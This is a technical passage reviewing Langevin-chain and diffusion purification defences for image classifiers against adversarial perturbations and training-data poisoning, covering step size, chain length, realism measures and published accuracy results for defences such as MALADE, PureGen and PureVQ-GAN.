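If a purifier used more noise than the training chains, the noise would overpower the gradient, which was trained with less noise. With less noise than in training, the gradient would dominate. The η sweep produced both failures. Changing τ is less drastic because it changes the gradient and noise terms together. A smaller τ should lead to nearly the same distribution of images, only more slowly, but a larger τ is risky.

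### Temperature in the 2022 models

The 2022 models have one more setting, which Hill and colleagues call the MCMC temperature. Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, is the family of random sampling methods that includes Langevin chains. The temperature is 0.0001 for the CIFAR-10 defence and 0.00001 for ImageNet. Such low values suggest an almost frozen chain with hardly any noise.

Hill and colleagues describe the setting as a fixed parameter "to regulate gradient strength at the beginning of training". This wording suggests that they divide the energy by the temperature T and leave the noise alone:

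$$X_{k+1} = X_k - \frac{\tau^2}{2T}\nabla U(X_k) + \tau Z_k$$

On this reading, the weight on the network's gradient is 0.5 for CIFAR-10 instead of 0.00005, and 20 for ImageNet instead of 0.0002. That would help early in training, because a newly initialised network has a weak gradient and its chains would otherwise be little more than random walks.

The alternative reading is to multiply the noise by the square root of T. The CIFAR-10 chain would then accumulate noise of only 0.004 over 1,500 updates, about one brightness level out of 255. Copies of an image would stay nearly identical, so averaging over 128 of them, as the 2022 defence does, would achieve little. Dividing the energy by T is therefore the more likely reading, and it leaves the time and noise totals in the table unchanged.

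Setting the temperature before training has a very different effect from changing it afterwards. If T is small from the start, the network learns a correspondingly small output, and U/T ends up at the scale the noise requires. In the η sweep, the network had already learned its scale at η = 1, so it could not compensate.

### Larger steps and the missing Metropolis correction

Simulated time grows with the square of the step size τ, so a defender could double τ and cover the same simulated time with a quarter of the updates. The directions in which images vary least limit how large τ can be. Along these directions the energy forms a narrow valley, and a large update overshoots the bottom and lands on the opposite slope.

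The Metropolis correction is the standard remedy. After each proposed update, the sampler compares the probabilities of the old and new images, allowing for how likely it was to propose the move in each direction. It sometimes rejects the new image and keeps the old one. With this check, the chain's long-run distribution is exactly the model's. The defence in *Robustifying models against adversarial attacks by Langevin dynamics* uses the Metropolis-adjusted form. The EBM defences omit the correction, a common practice that Nijkamp and colleagues describe as acceptable when the step size is small enough.

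For a quadratic valley with curvature λ, the cost of the omission has an exact formula. The uncorrected chain settles into a distribution whose variance is too large by the factor

$$\frac{1}{1-\tau^2\lambda/4}$$

and when τ²λ reaches 4, it never settles at all. To apply this to images, we need the narrowest spread in the training data. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu added Gaussian noise of 0.02 to the training photographs, which guarantees a spread of at least 0.02 in every direction. If the model fits the noisy photographs well, the largest curvature is about 1/0.02², or 2,500. The table shows what different step sizes would then do, with the simulated time held at 0.075.

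| Step size τ | Updates needed | Excess variance in the narrowest direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 6,000 | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 1,500 | 6.7% |
| 0.02 | 375 | 33% |
| 0.04 | 94 | the chain is unstable |

The published step size of 0.01 looks like a sensible compromise. Halving it would quadruple the computation to remove a small error, while doubling it would add visible grain. Without the noise added to the training photographs, the distribution could be so narrow in some directions that even a step size of 0.01 would be unstable. This noise may also help explain the larger step on ImageNet, where Hill and colleagues list a data noise of 0.03 and a step size of 0.02. The same formula gives an excess variance of 12.5% for that combination.

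The actual error is probably smaller than these percentages suggest, because the training chains also omit the correction. Training compares the chain's samples with photographs, so if the samples spread too widely, the network learns a steeper energy until they match. The learned energy is therefore tuned to the step size used in training, which gives the defender another reason to keep τ at that value.

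Omitting the Metropolis correction doesn't seem to cause the oversaturation in long chains. Nijkamp and colleagues included it when they ran long chains on models of flower photographs, and the non-convergent model still drifted to oversaturated images while the convergent one stayed realistic. The inequality that stops D_K from rising holds with or without the correction. The omission does help an attacker who has exact gradients. A Metropolis sampler can switch abruptly from accepting a move to rejecting it when the input changes slightly, and a gradient cannot capture the switch. Without the correction, if the network is smooth, the final image changes smoothly with the attacked one for any fixed draw of noise.

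## How many steps: measured accuracy as the chain grows

Training fixes the step size, so the defender's main choice is the number of updates, K. In *Stochastic Security*, Hill, Mitchell and Zhu measured how accuracy changes as K grows with the step size fixed at 0.01.

### The step-count curve

They used 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images to measure natural accuracy at each chain length, and robust accuracy under a BPDA+EOT attack on a defence of that length. To save computation, the attacker averaged each gradient over 7 chains instead of the 15 in their main evaluation. This weakened the attack a little, so the curve slightly overstates robustness even to BPDA+EOT.

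Chains of up to 100 updates gave almost no robustness. Beyond that, robust accuracy rose gradually and levelled off at around 2,000 updates. Both update counts are approximate readings from a plot, since Hill, Mitchell and Zhu did not publish the values in a table. With 1,000 images, chance can also shift each measured accuracy by about three percentage points either way.

They chose 1,500 updates as a compromise between robustness, natural accuracy and computation. Computation grows in proportion to the number of updates, K, so 2,000 updates would have taken a third more computation for little extra robustness. Natural accuracy also falls as the chain gets longer.

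Accumulated noise is too weak to hide the attack, so any forgetting comes mostly from the energy gradient. In the earlier quadratic picture, 100 updates shrink a displacement by a factor of e only where the curvature is at least 200, while 2,000 updates do so where it is at least 10. If the rise in accuracy between 100 and 2,000 updates reflects forgetting, much of the perturbation probably lies in directions with curvatures between 10 and 200.

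The attack changes along with the defence. At K = 0 there is no purification, so treating it as the identity is exact. With each further update, the BPDA gradient omits more of how the chain responds to a change in the input. Robust accuracy can therefore rise because the chain retains less of its input or because the attacker's gradient becomes less useful, and the curve combines the two effects.

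### The same perturbation after 10 and 1,500 updates

A base-classifier attack avoids this problem because its strength doesn't depend on K. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu ran this attack on their own defence and on the earlier energy models of Du and Mordatch and of Grathwohl and colleagues, using two chain lengths. Each cell below gives natural accuracy, then robust accuracy. The 1,500-update results for the two earlier models come from 1,000 images.

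| Energy model | No purification | K = 10 | K = 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill, Mitchell and Zhu | 95.30% / 0.00% | 95.86% / 0.01% | 84.12% / 78.91% |
| Du and Mordatch | 47.14% / 32.19% | 48.85% / 36.74% | 48.7% / 37.5% |
| Grathwohl and colleagues | 92.82% / 9.29% | 90.93% / 12.55% | 75.5% / 23.8% |

For the 2021 defence, the attack still worked on practically every image after ten updates. After 1,500 updates, robust accuracy was 94% of natural accuracy, so the attack changed few of the labels that the defence would otherwise have got right. This is good evidence that a long chain removes a perturbation not designed to survive it. The defence lost 11 points of natural accuracy and gained 79 points of robust accuracy.

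The trade-off was much worse for the model of Grathwohl and colleagues, which lost 17 points of natural accuracy over 1,500 updates and gained fewer than 15 points of robustness. Its long chains oversaturate. Du and Mordatch's model also oversaturates, but its accuracy hardly changed between 10 and 1,500 updates, probably because their defence keeps the chain within a small region around the input image. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu argue that this limit curbs oversaturation but also preserves part of the perturbation, however long the chain runs.

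The rows differ in network, classifier and training, so the table can't show that convergence alone made the difference. The step-count experiment offers a more controlled comparison. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu trained a second EBM with the same network and procedure, except for the optimiser, the rule that adjusts the network's weights. The convergent model switched from Adam to plain stochastic gradient descent partway through training, while the second model used Adam throughout and turned out non-convergent. In tests of up to 1,000 updates, the second model never combined high natural accuracy with high robust accuracy.

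An attack that takes the purification into account lowers the 2021 defence's accuracy far more. In their main evaluation, Hill, Mitchell and Zhu ran BPDA+EOT on the full CIFAR-10 test set, with 50 attack steps and five random restarts, and measured a robust accuracy of 54.90% at K = 1,500. That figure is not a reliable estimate of the defence's strength, because the exact-gradient attack by Du and colleagues in 2026 left only about 6% on a retrained, smooth version. The robust accuracies at different step counts therefore show how the defence fared against one approximate attack. The natural accuracies don't have this weakness because they involve no attack.

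### The price in class information

The 11-point fall in natural accuracy means a net loss of about 1,100 correctly classified images in a test set of 10,000. In those images, the chain removed or obscured something the classifier needed.

Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how much class information the chain can have destroyed. If there are ten equally common classes and a classifier errs on a fraction e of the images, the mutual information between the label Y and the image it receives must satisfy

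$$I(Y; X_K) \ge \log_2 10 - h(e) - e\log_2 9$$

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). The bound applies to a single output image, so it needs single-chain accuracy, which Du and colleagues put at 75.88% for their smooth model, against 84.51% when they averaged 50 chains. An error rate of 24.12% means that one output image still carries at least 1.76 bits about the class. A label with ten equally likely values holds 3.32 bits, so the chain destroyed at most 1.56 bits, or less than half.

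The true loss may be much smaller, because a better classifier might recover labels that this one misses. If retraining the classifier on the chain's outputs restored its accuracy, the outputs must have contained the class information in a form it had not learned to recognize. Accuracy that stayed at 84% would strengthen the case that the information was lost.

The lost accuracy has several possible causes. A chain may cross a ridge and end on a realistic image of another class. It may stay among similar images but change the small details that distinguish a cat from a dog. It may also become oversaturated. The published measurements largely distinguish oversaturation from the other causes, but they are much less useful for distinguishing a jump to another class from a loss of detail.

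### Realism by chain length

The usual measure of realism is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. An image-recognition network called Inception converts every image into a list of features. With μ_g and Σ_g for the mean and covariance of the features in the generated set, and μ_r and Σ_r for those in the real set,

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert\mu_g-\mu_r\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_g+\Sigma_r-2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_r)^{1/2}\right)$$

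A lower score is better, and identical means and covariances give zero.

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu started chains from training photographs and plotted FID for up to 10,000 updates. The convergent model's score stayed fairly low over many updates, while the non-convergent model's rose quickly as oversaturated images appeared. General oversaturation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the convergent model's 11-point loss at 1,500 updates, but it very likely explains the non-convergent model's failure.

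Hill and colleagues later tracked FID in three CIFAR-10 models trained for different chain lengths. The image generator produced its best pictures at around 250 updates and eventually produced defective ones. The defensive model's FID stayed reasonably low for about 2,000 updates before the model also deteriorated. The third model, trained for very long chains, had an FID of 49.2 after 100,000 updates and 51.7 after a million.

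For comparison, their image generator scored 22.1 at its best chain length. They computed that score from 50,000 images and the long-chain scores from 5,000. Smaller samples give somewhat higher scores, but a gap this wide suggests that the long-run images were less realistic. The third model is stable, though, with almost no further decline over 900,000 updates.

FID describes a whole set of images, so it can miss a minority of bad ones. Hill and colleagues saw oversaturation and distortion in some of their million-update samples even though the overall score had barely moved. FID also can't detect a change of class. If half the frogs became realistic trucks and an equal number of trucks became realistic frogs, the mixture would be much the same and FID would hardly change, but the classifier would get all of those images wrong. A low score makes widespread oversaturation unlikely, but images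 may still have changed class or lost detail.

### Finer classes lose more

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu used the same attack and defence settings on the house-number set SVHN and on CIFAR-100. The robust accuracies below are for BPDA+EOT at 8/255. An exact-gradient attack greatly lowered the CIFAR-10 figure, so the SVHN and CIFAR-100 figures probably overstate robustness too.

| Dataset | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust as a share of natural |
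|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 92.23% | 67.55% | 73% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.12% | 54.90% | 65% |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.66% | 26.10% | 51% |

CIFAR-100 is harder for any classifier, so purification accounts for only part of its low natural accuracy. Networks of the design Hill, Mitchell and Zhu used usually score around 80% on CIFAR-100 and above 95% on SVHN without a defence. Purification therefore lowered accuracy by roughly 30 points on CIFAR-100, 11 on CIFAR-10 and only a few on SVHN.

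The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because SVHN and CIFAR-10 both have ten. Digits differ in large, simple strokes, which a chain can redraw roughly without often turning a 3 into an 8. Many CIFAR-100 classes differ only in small features. The maple, oak and willow tree classes, for example, may differ only in a few patches of texture at 32 by 32 pixels. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu similarly suggest that more stable images would help most where accurate classification depends on precise features.

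The pattern fits a loss of detail, but it doesn't rule out jumps between classes. Regions for similar classes may have only low energy barriers between them, so chains would cross more often in CIFAR-100 even if they kept every detail until they crossed. The classifier is also less certain with a hundred labels to choose from, so a smaller change to the image can cause a mistake.

The type of mistake would be more informative than overall accuracy, which counts all mistakes the same way. CIFAR-100 sorts its classes into 20 broader groups, such as trees and large carnivores. If purified maples mostly became oaks, the likely cause would be lost detail or low ridges. If they became buses, the chain must have travelled much further.

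The 11-point loss on CIFAR-10 remains after the defence averages 150 chains per image. Averaging cancels most errors that affect only a few chains, such as rare, random escapes from a deep valley. The remaining loss must therefore come largely from images whose chains usually lead the classifier to the wrong label, either because the ridge beside the image is low or because the chains settle in a region that doesn't preserve its class.

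### A score model that lost the class first

Hill and colleagues also tried the same kind of purification with a score model, which estimates the gradient of the log probability directly and has no energy function. This estimate replaces −∇U in the Langevin update. Score models are trained on photographs with various amounts of added noise. Hill and colleagues used an existing model at its smallest noise level, 0.01, where its output should be closest to the gradient for clean photographs. They started chains directly from natural or attacked CIFAR-10 images and measured accuracy on 125 of them at various chain lengths, under a BPDA+EOT attack.

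No chain length tested gave a significant defence. The chains soon drifted towards saturated colours, and natural accuracy fell sharply before any robustness appeared. With only 125 images, each accuracy is uncertain by up to nine points either way, but that error is too small to explain the lack of a working defence.

The result conflicts with *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models*, which reported successful purification with a model of this type. Hill and colleagues say they could not obtain a comparable defence when they started sampling directly from the images. Their experiment is therefore evidence against running a score model's chain exactly as one would run an EBM's, but they expect that some defence with score models is possible.

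They attribute the drift to training. A score model is trained without running any chains, so its training never includes the images that its own chain reaches after hundreds of updates, and a small bias can build up uncorrected. An EBM trains on samples from its own chains and can learn to correct this drift. Koehler and Vuong's guarantee for chains that start from data also required an accurate learned gradient. Here even chains from unattacked photographs went wrong, which suggests that the gradient was not accurate enough for runs of this length.

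### How to read a step-count curve

A plot of natural and robust accuracy against K is much easier to interpret alongside a measure of realism such as FID. Natural accuracy falls both when a chain mixes between classes and when a model drifts, and realism distinguishes the two cases.

| Condition | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain too short | close to the undefended classifier's | close to zero | low |
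| Chain too long | falling towards chance | close to natural accuracy and falling with it | stable |
| Model drifts | falls early | stays low throughout | rises |

The chain in the 2021 defence at K = 10 is clearly too short, and the remedy is more updates. If the model drifts, as the score model and the non-convergent EBM both did, more updates do not help, because natural accuracy collapses before the chain has removed the perturbation, and the defender needs a better model.

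A chain that is too long still produces realistic images, but more of them show the wrong class. The 2021 defence still had 84% natural accuracy after 1,500 updates, far above the 10% of a fully mixed chain. The shape of the decline can also help identify its cause. Mixing within a region should remove fine detail and then do no further harm, so natural accuracy would drop and level off. Escapes between regions accumulate, so they would cause a longer, steadier decline.

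The turning points apply only to the model they were measured on, and the ImageNet defence of Hill and colleagues used just 200 updates. Training also affects the results, even when the network is the same. In *Stochastic Security as a Performance Metric for Quantum-enhanced Generative AI*, Crum, Sunny and colleagues (2023) trained five EBMs with different numbers of Langevin updates per training step, then used each to purify images for the same classifier with a chain of 1,500 updates. Models trained with longer chains made the classifier more robust and brought its confidence closer to its actual accuracy. Poor robustness at 1,500 updates may therefore come from the model's training, in which case a longer purification chain would not help.

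How robust accuracy changes with chain length also depends on the attack, so a chain can seem long enough against one attack and too short against another. At K = 1,500, the smooth model of Du and colleagues kept 49.8% robust accuracy under BPDA+EOT but collapsed under the exact-gradient attack, which is consistent with a chain that is too short.

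## Ways to keep the class while removing the perturbation

When a defender adjusts only the chain length, robustness trades off against natural accuracy, and the energy model determines the rate. Researchers have tried to improve that rate by retraining the model, steering the chain towards a class, limiting how far it can move, and replacing most of the sampling with denoising. Others purify training images instead of test images, which changes the consequences when the chain loses an image's class.

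### Training the model for the chain it will run

The EBM in *Stochastic Security* stayed stable for 100,000 updates or more, although the defence needed fewer than 2,000. In 2022, Hill and colleagues accepted models that stay realistic for only about 2,000 updates, because requiring longer stability had kept the method from working on larger datasets.

A fresh 2,000-update chain for every adjustment of the network would make training far too slow. Hill and colleagues instead keep a bank of images left over from earlier chains, with 20,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Each training step has four parts:

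1. Draw a batch of images from the bank and a batch of real photographs.
2. Run K = 100 Langevin updates on the images from the bank.
3. Adjust the network to lower the energy of the photographs and raise the energy of the updated images.
4. Put each updated image back in the bank or, with a small probability p, replace it with a new one from a generator.

The generator is a separate network that produces a realistic image in one pass. Hill and colleagues use one that is already trained and keep it fixed. An image goes through 1/p runs on average before a restart, which makes K/p updates in total. To reach an average of K_def updates, they set

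$$p = \frac{K}{K_{\text{def}}} = \frac{100}{2000} = 0.05$$

Lifetimes vary widely around that average. The chance that an image survives 15 runs in a row is 0.95^15, so at any time about 46% of the bank has gone through at least 1,500 updates since its last restart. If these long-lived images start to oversaturate, training raises their energy and corrects the drift.

The older defence never restarted its stored images, and they tended to get stuck and keep their defects for a long time. Its bank of images was also too small to represent the variety of ImageNet. Restarting from pure noise mixes half-formed pictures with finished ones, which can destabilise training. Restarts can instead use images from a generator, which look realistic from the start. Hill and colleagues note that real photographs would work too.

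Earlier versions of the network made most of the updates to each image in the bank, so an image's history isn't a true chain of the current network. This mismatch is small only if the network has barely changed since those updates. Hill and colleagues therefore reduce the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network, from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ during training. Twenty runs of 100 updates then behave much like one chain of 2,000. When they trained a CIFAR-10 model without these reductions, its images did not stay realistic for 1,500 updates.

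A low learning rate probably mattered more for the convergent model in *Stochastic Security* than its switch away from the Adam optimiser. The 2022 defensive models used Adam throughout, as did the model that stayed fairly realistic for a million updates.

On CIFAR-10, the 2022 defence had 79% natural accuracy and 56.7% robust accuracy under BPDA+EOT at 8/255. Compared with the 2021 defence, it lost five points of natural accuracy and gained less than two points of robustness. The comparison isn't exact, because the 2022 attack averaged its gradients over 48 chains instead of 15. The text and the parameter tables disagree about the restart probability (0.05 in the text, 0.025 in the tables) as well as the step count. With the tables' values, stored images would average 4,000 updates before a restart, and a purification chain of 2,000 updates instead of 1,500 could itself explain much of the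 loss in natural accuracy.

The method's main achievement was the first EBM defence on ImageNet. With 200 updates and perturbations of up to 2/255, it had 68.4% natural and 41.8% robust accuracy. Two adversarially trained classifiers in the same comparison had robust accuracies of about 43%, with natural accuracies of 60.9% and 64.4%. Hill and colleagues also ran a stronger attack, with 200 attack steps instead of 50 and 32 chains per gradient instead of 16, which lowered robust accuracy to 38% on 1,600 images. This drop of almost four points is more than chance would usually produce in samples of this size, although they describe it as consistent with the main result. An exact-gradient attack might lower robust accuracy much further, as it did for the CIFAR-10 defence.

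The 2022 models differ from the 2021 model in several ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of training chain length. The five models that Crum and colleagues trained, with 50 to 200 Langevin updates per training step, are a more direct test. Longer training chains raised natural accuracy as well as robust accuracy under both a base-classifier attack and BPDA+EOT. This is the best evidence for better training as a remedy, because lengthening the purification chain usually improves one kind of accuracy at the expense of the other.

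Crum and colleagues never restarted their stored images, so a model with longer runs also received more Langevin updates over training. The benefit might therefore come from the total amount of sampling rather than the length of each run.

They also extrapolated their results to estimate how many updates per training step would restore the classifier's original accuracy. The estimates range from 247 to 655, all beyond the 200 they tested. The estimates are inconsistent, with 380 updates for perturbations of up to 4/255 but only 247 for the stronger 5/255 attack, so they support the general trend but don't give a reliable target.

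### Steering the chain by class

Longer training chains make the model more stable, but they don't align its metastable regions with the classes. MALADE, the defence in *Robustifying models against adversarial attacks by Langevin dynamics*, tries to use class information directly to stop a chain from settling in a nearby cluster of likely images with a different label.

MALADE replaces the usual gradient with an average of the gradients for each class:

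$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{p(y\mid x_t)}\big[\nabla_x \log p(x_t\mid y)\big] + \kappa$$

Here α weights the gradient, κ is Gaussian noise, and p(x|y) is the distribution of images in class y. If the current image has a 90% chance of being a 6 and a 10% chance of being a 5, the chain mainly follows the gradient for sixes. The method is named after the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm but omits the accept-or-reject step, so its updates are uncorrected, like those of the EBM defences.

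The gradient comes from a denoising autoencoder, a network r trained to recover an image from a noisy copy. When the noise variance σ² is small, the change the network makes, r(x) − x, is close to σ²∇log p(x). To include class information, Srinivasan and colleagues add a training term that favors restored images the classifier labels correctly.

In one example of the benefit, an attacker had altered a handwritten 6 so that the classifier labelled it "8". An unconditional chain removed the misleading pattern, but the defence still failed because the chain crossed into a neighbouring class, turning the digit into a 5 within 25 updates. MALADE's chain removed the pattern and kept the digit a 6.

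On MNIST handwritten digits, the conditional chain was more accurate than the unconditional one at every attack strength. The comparison used only projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack that repeatedly steps along the gradient and returns to the allowed range. PGD was weak against MALADE because purification made the gradients unreliable. With changes of up to 0.3 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, an ordinary classifier protected by MALADE scored 94.2% under PGD but 82.5% under BPDA+EOT. At 0.4, its accuracy under BPDA+EOT was 62.2%. An attack that concentrates its changes on fewer pixels reduced accuracy to 31%.

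On CIFAR-10, MALADE scored only 0.48% against a PGD attack at 8/255, while the undefended classifier scored zero. It raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained classifier only from 32.9% to 33.9%. MNIST images are much easier to purify because most of their pixels are nearly black or white, so a purifier can often guess the original values. The MNIST result is therefore weak evidence that class steering would help with photographs.

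There is also a mathematical problem. By Bayes' rule, p(x|y) = p(y|x)p(x)/p(y), and p(y) doesn't depend on the image. The conditional gradient therefore becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(y\mid x)}\big[\nabla\log p(x\mid y)\big] = \nabla\log p(x) + \sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)} = \nabla\log p(x) + \nabla\sum_y p(y\mid x)$$

The class probabilities always add up to one, so the last term is zero. If the probabilities are exact, the average of the class gradients is the ordinary gradient, and MALADE doesn't steer at all. The theorem behind its training method assumes exact class probabilities, so the improvement on MNIST must come from the ways the trained network departs from the theorem. Perhaps the network learned to restore digits in a form that the classifier recognises easily.

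Inexact class estimates allow steering, but they depend on the current image, which at the start is the attacked one. If the attack makes the model classify a frog as a truck, the steering pulls the image towards trucks. An estimate that stayed correct under attack would avoid this, but a defender who had one would already have a robust classifier and little need to purify.

Du and Mordatch's defence avoids guessing the class by running a separate chain for every class. With ten classes, this takes ten times as many chains, and it works only if the model's energies rank the classes correctly, which theirs did for only about half of unattacked CIFAR-10 images. Another option would be to run an ordinary chain first and begin steering once the perturbation has weakened, but the ordinary chain could lose the class before then.

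### Keeping the chain close to the input

Du and Mordatch also limited how far a chain could move from its starting image. A simple way is to check every colour value after each update and move any that differs from its starting value by more than r back to the limit. Researchers call the allowed region a ball, but it is a box with 3,072 dimensions because each value has its own limit. If r is small, no picture in the box looks like a different object, so the chain can't turn a frog into a truck.

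The weakness is that the box is centred on the attacked image. If r is less than 8/255, the chain can't fully undo an attack that shifts values by 8/255. A larger r makes the clean image reachable, but the position of the box still depends on the attacked image, however long the chain runs.

A flat energy shows how much information the box can preserve. After enough updates, the chain is equally likely to be anywhere in its box. Suppose an attacker shifts every colour value by s. The boxes around the clean and attacked images then overlap in a fraction 1 − s/(2r) of their width along each of the 3,072 dimensions, so the total variation distance between the two outputs is

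$$D_\infty = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{s}{2r}\right)^{3072}$$

With s = 8/255 and r = 80/255, each colour value can move ten times as far as the attacker shifted it. The boxes overlap by 95% in each dimension, but across all 3,072 dimensions the overlap is only 0.95³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻⁶⁸, so D is practically 1. An ideal observer could almost always tell the clean start from the attacked one, even after infinitely many updates. Without the box, a chain that mixes fully would eventually reach D = 0.

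A real energy is not flat, and a strong gradient could pull both chains towards the same images in the overlap. A classifier may also ignore differences that an ideal observer would notice. But in the base-classifier tests in *Stochastic Security*, the natural and robust accuracy of Du and Mordatch's defence hardly changed between 10 and 1,500 updates. We would expect this if the limit preserved both the class and much of the perturbation, although the model's weaknesses may have contributed.

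### Replacing most of the chain with denoising

Yoon, Hwang and Lee shortened purification by using a model trained to remove noise. In *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models*, they add Gaussian noise to the image once, then follow the score model's gradient for a few updates without adding more. They repeat this ten times with different noise and average the classifier's outputs. The initial noise matters because the model learned from noisy photographs. Hill and colleagues did not add it in their failed score-model test. The amount of added noise, σ, takes the place of chain length, and the CIFAR-10 results below change with σ much as they would with the number of steps.

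| Added noise σ | Natural accuracy | Under BPDA+EOT | Under a base-classifier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93.35% | 6.08% | 66.94% |
| 0.10 | 93.09% | 41.06% | 87.13% |
| 0.20 | 86.80% | 67.36% | 85.74% |
| 0.25 | 86.14% | 70.01% | 83.93% |
| 0.30 | 80.98% | 69.06% | 78.89% |
| 0.40 | 77.41% | 69.67% | 75.80% |

Against BPDA+EOT, raising the noise above 0.25 lowered natural accuracy without improving robustness, while 0.10 was enough for the base-classifier attack. The best amount of noise, like the best chain length, therefore depends on the attacker. After noise of 0.25, an ideal observer would still identify a full 8/255 perturbation more than 99.9% of the time, so most of the information about the perturbation has to be lost during denoising. Robust accuracy also depends on the attacker's effort. At σ = 0.25, it fell from 76.5% to 67.6% when the attacker used 50 draws of noise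 per gradient instead of one. Yoon, Hwang and Lee recovered most of the lost natural accuracy by first checking the size of the model's gradient, which is usually larger on attacked images, and treating images that looked natural more gently. Natural accuracy rose to 95.7%, with 69.9% under BPDA+EOT. But an attacker can aim for a small gradient as well as a wrong label, and in their own tests such attacks often produced images the check would miss.

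Diffusion purification extends the same idea. A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually turns photographs into noise. The defender runs the noising process part of the way to drown out the perturbation, then uses the model to recover a clean picture. The stopping point corresponds to chain length, and according to *Divide and Conquer* (2025), earlier theoretical work proved that it can be neither too early nor too late. Too little noise leaves the attack in place, and too much removes the content that identifies the object. Some versions use the attacked image as a guide during denoising. *Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (2024) describes one of these as greatly reducing the effect of attacks. This guidance works like a softer version of the ball and has the same weakness, because a guide that preserves the frog can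 also preserve the perturbation. *Divide and Conquer* instead varies the noise across the image, on the grounds that a uniform noise level makes it hard to remove the attack and keep the content. This could help if the parts that need the most cleaning are not the parts that show the class, but an attacker who knows how the defence distributes its noise could concentrate the perturbation where the noise is weakest. Exact gradients are a harder test for all of these methods than BPDA+EOT.

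### Cleaning poisoned training images

An attacker can also tamper with the images used to train a classifier. In a typical data-poisoning attack, they alter about 1% of the training images by up to 8/255 or 16/255 per colour value and leave the labels correct, so the images look normal to anyone who checks them. The trained classifier works well on most images but makes the mistakes the attacker planned, for example whenever an image contains a hidden trigger pattern.

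*PureGen* (Bhat, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) purifies the training images before the classifier learns from them, using either Langevin updates with an EBM or a diffusion model. The classifier then trains as usual and needs no purification after training. The method makes one purified copy of each image, so it cannot correct a bad result by averaging over chains. If a chain turns a frog into a bird, the classifier trains on a picture of a bird labelled "frog".

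To choose a chain length, Bhat and colleagues measured the distance from each purified poisoned image to the original clean image. The distance fell until around 150 Langevin updates and then grew. From about 150 updates, the purified image was also closer to the clean image than to the poisoned one. They used 150 Langevin updates or 75 diffusion steps when training a classifier from scratch against changes of up to 8/255. Across all their experiments, the Langevin chains ranged from 150 to 1,000 updates.

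The measurement is useful because the clean image is known to match its label, so a chain that ends close to it will usually keep the class. But distance is only a rough guide, because a small change in the right place can affect a classifier more than a large change in the background. A defender would also need clean images and poisoned versions of them to find the minimum, which depends on the type and size of the attack.

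These chains are much shorter than the 1,500 updates used on test images, but the models and step sizes may differ, so step counts alone don't show how much less class information they lose. The attacks are also easier to remove, because existing poisoning methods, much like a base-classifier attack, don't account for purification. They also need many altered images to influence training together, so partly removing the perturbations may be enough to stop them.

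*PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) compared several defences on CIFAR-10. Gradient Matching and Bullseye Polytope try to make the classifier mislabel chosen images, while Narcissus plants a trigger. Each cell gives the share of attacks that succeeded, then the classifier's natural accuracy.

| Defence | Gradient Matching | Narcissus | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% / 94.8% | 44.0% / 94.9% | 46% / 89.8% |
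| JPEG compression | 0% / 90.0% | 1.8% / 92.9% | 0% / 90.4% |
| PureGen, Langevin | 1% / 93.0% | 1.4% / 92.9% | 0% / 87.5% |
| PureGen, diffusion | 0% / 90.9% | 1.6% / 91.0% | 0% / 91.5% |
| PureVQ-GAN | 0% / 92.8% | 1.6% / 94.6% | 0% / 91.4% |

Langevin purification lowered natural accuracy by about two points in each column, compared with 11 points for the 2021 defence on test images. Shorter chains probably explain part of the difference. The classifier also learns from the whole training set, so a few wrong labels do limited damage. If purification changed the class of 1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, it would create 500 wrong labels. The attacker poisons the same number of images, but random mistakes don't push the classifier towards a common target. Systematic mistakes would be worse, because if the chain often turned cats into dogs, the classifier would learn to confuse the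 two even on images it had never seen.

JPEG compression stopped the attacks almost as well as the generative methods. This weakens the case for sampling, because an attack that ordinary compression can remove doesn't test a Langevin chain very hard. The generative methods' advantage here is in natural accuracy, and it is inconsistent. Compared with JPEG, the Langevin version of PureGen had natural accuracy three points higher against Gradient Matching, equal against Narcissus, and three points lower against Bullseye Polytope.

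Purifying fewer images can reduce the risk of wrong labels. Bhat and colleagues found that poisoned images had much higher energy than clean ones, so they also tried purifying only the highest-energy images. The rest keep their original pixels and therefore their class. This selection depends on a clear energy difference, which Hill, Mitchell and Zhu did not find in their attacks on test images. A poisoner who knew the model could also try to keep the energy low, just as an attacker can try to avoid the gradient check used with the score model.

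*DataElixir* (Zhou, Lv and colleagues, 2024) puts each training image through diffusion purification and flags it as possibly poisoned if its predicted label changes along the way. It then selects purified versions of the flagged images and trains a clean model to work out their correct labels, which avoids assuming that the original label still fits. However, the predicted label can change either because purification removed a trigger or because it damaged a clean image, and the clean model has to distinguish the two.

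PureVQ-GAN uses no Langevin chain. An encoder turns each image into an 8-by-8 grid of vectors and replaces each vector with the closest match from a learned list of 512. A decoder then rebuilds the image in a single pass. During training, a second network is trained to distinguish rebuilt images from real ones, which encourages the decoder to produce sharp images. Without that network, the defence still stopped the poison, but the images were blurry and the classifier was less accurate.

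Each of the 64 grid positions is filled by one of the 512 vectors in the list, which takes 9 bits to specify. The rebuilt image can therefore carry at most 576 bits about the input, compared with 24,576 bits in the uncompressed original. That is still far more than the 3.3 bits needed to name one of ten classes. This method discards most of the information at once, whereas a Langevin chain loses it gradually. A smaller list of 64 vectors, which allows 384 bits, also reduced poison success to almost zero, and the larger list mainly improved detail.

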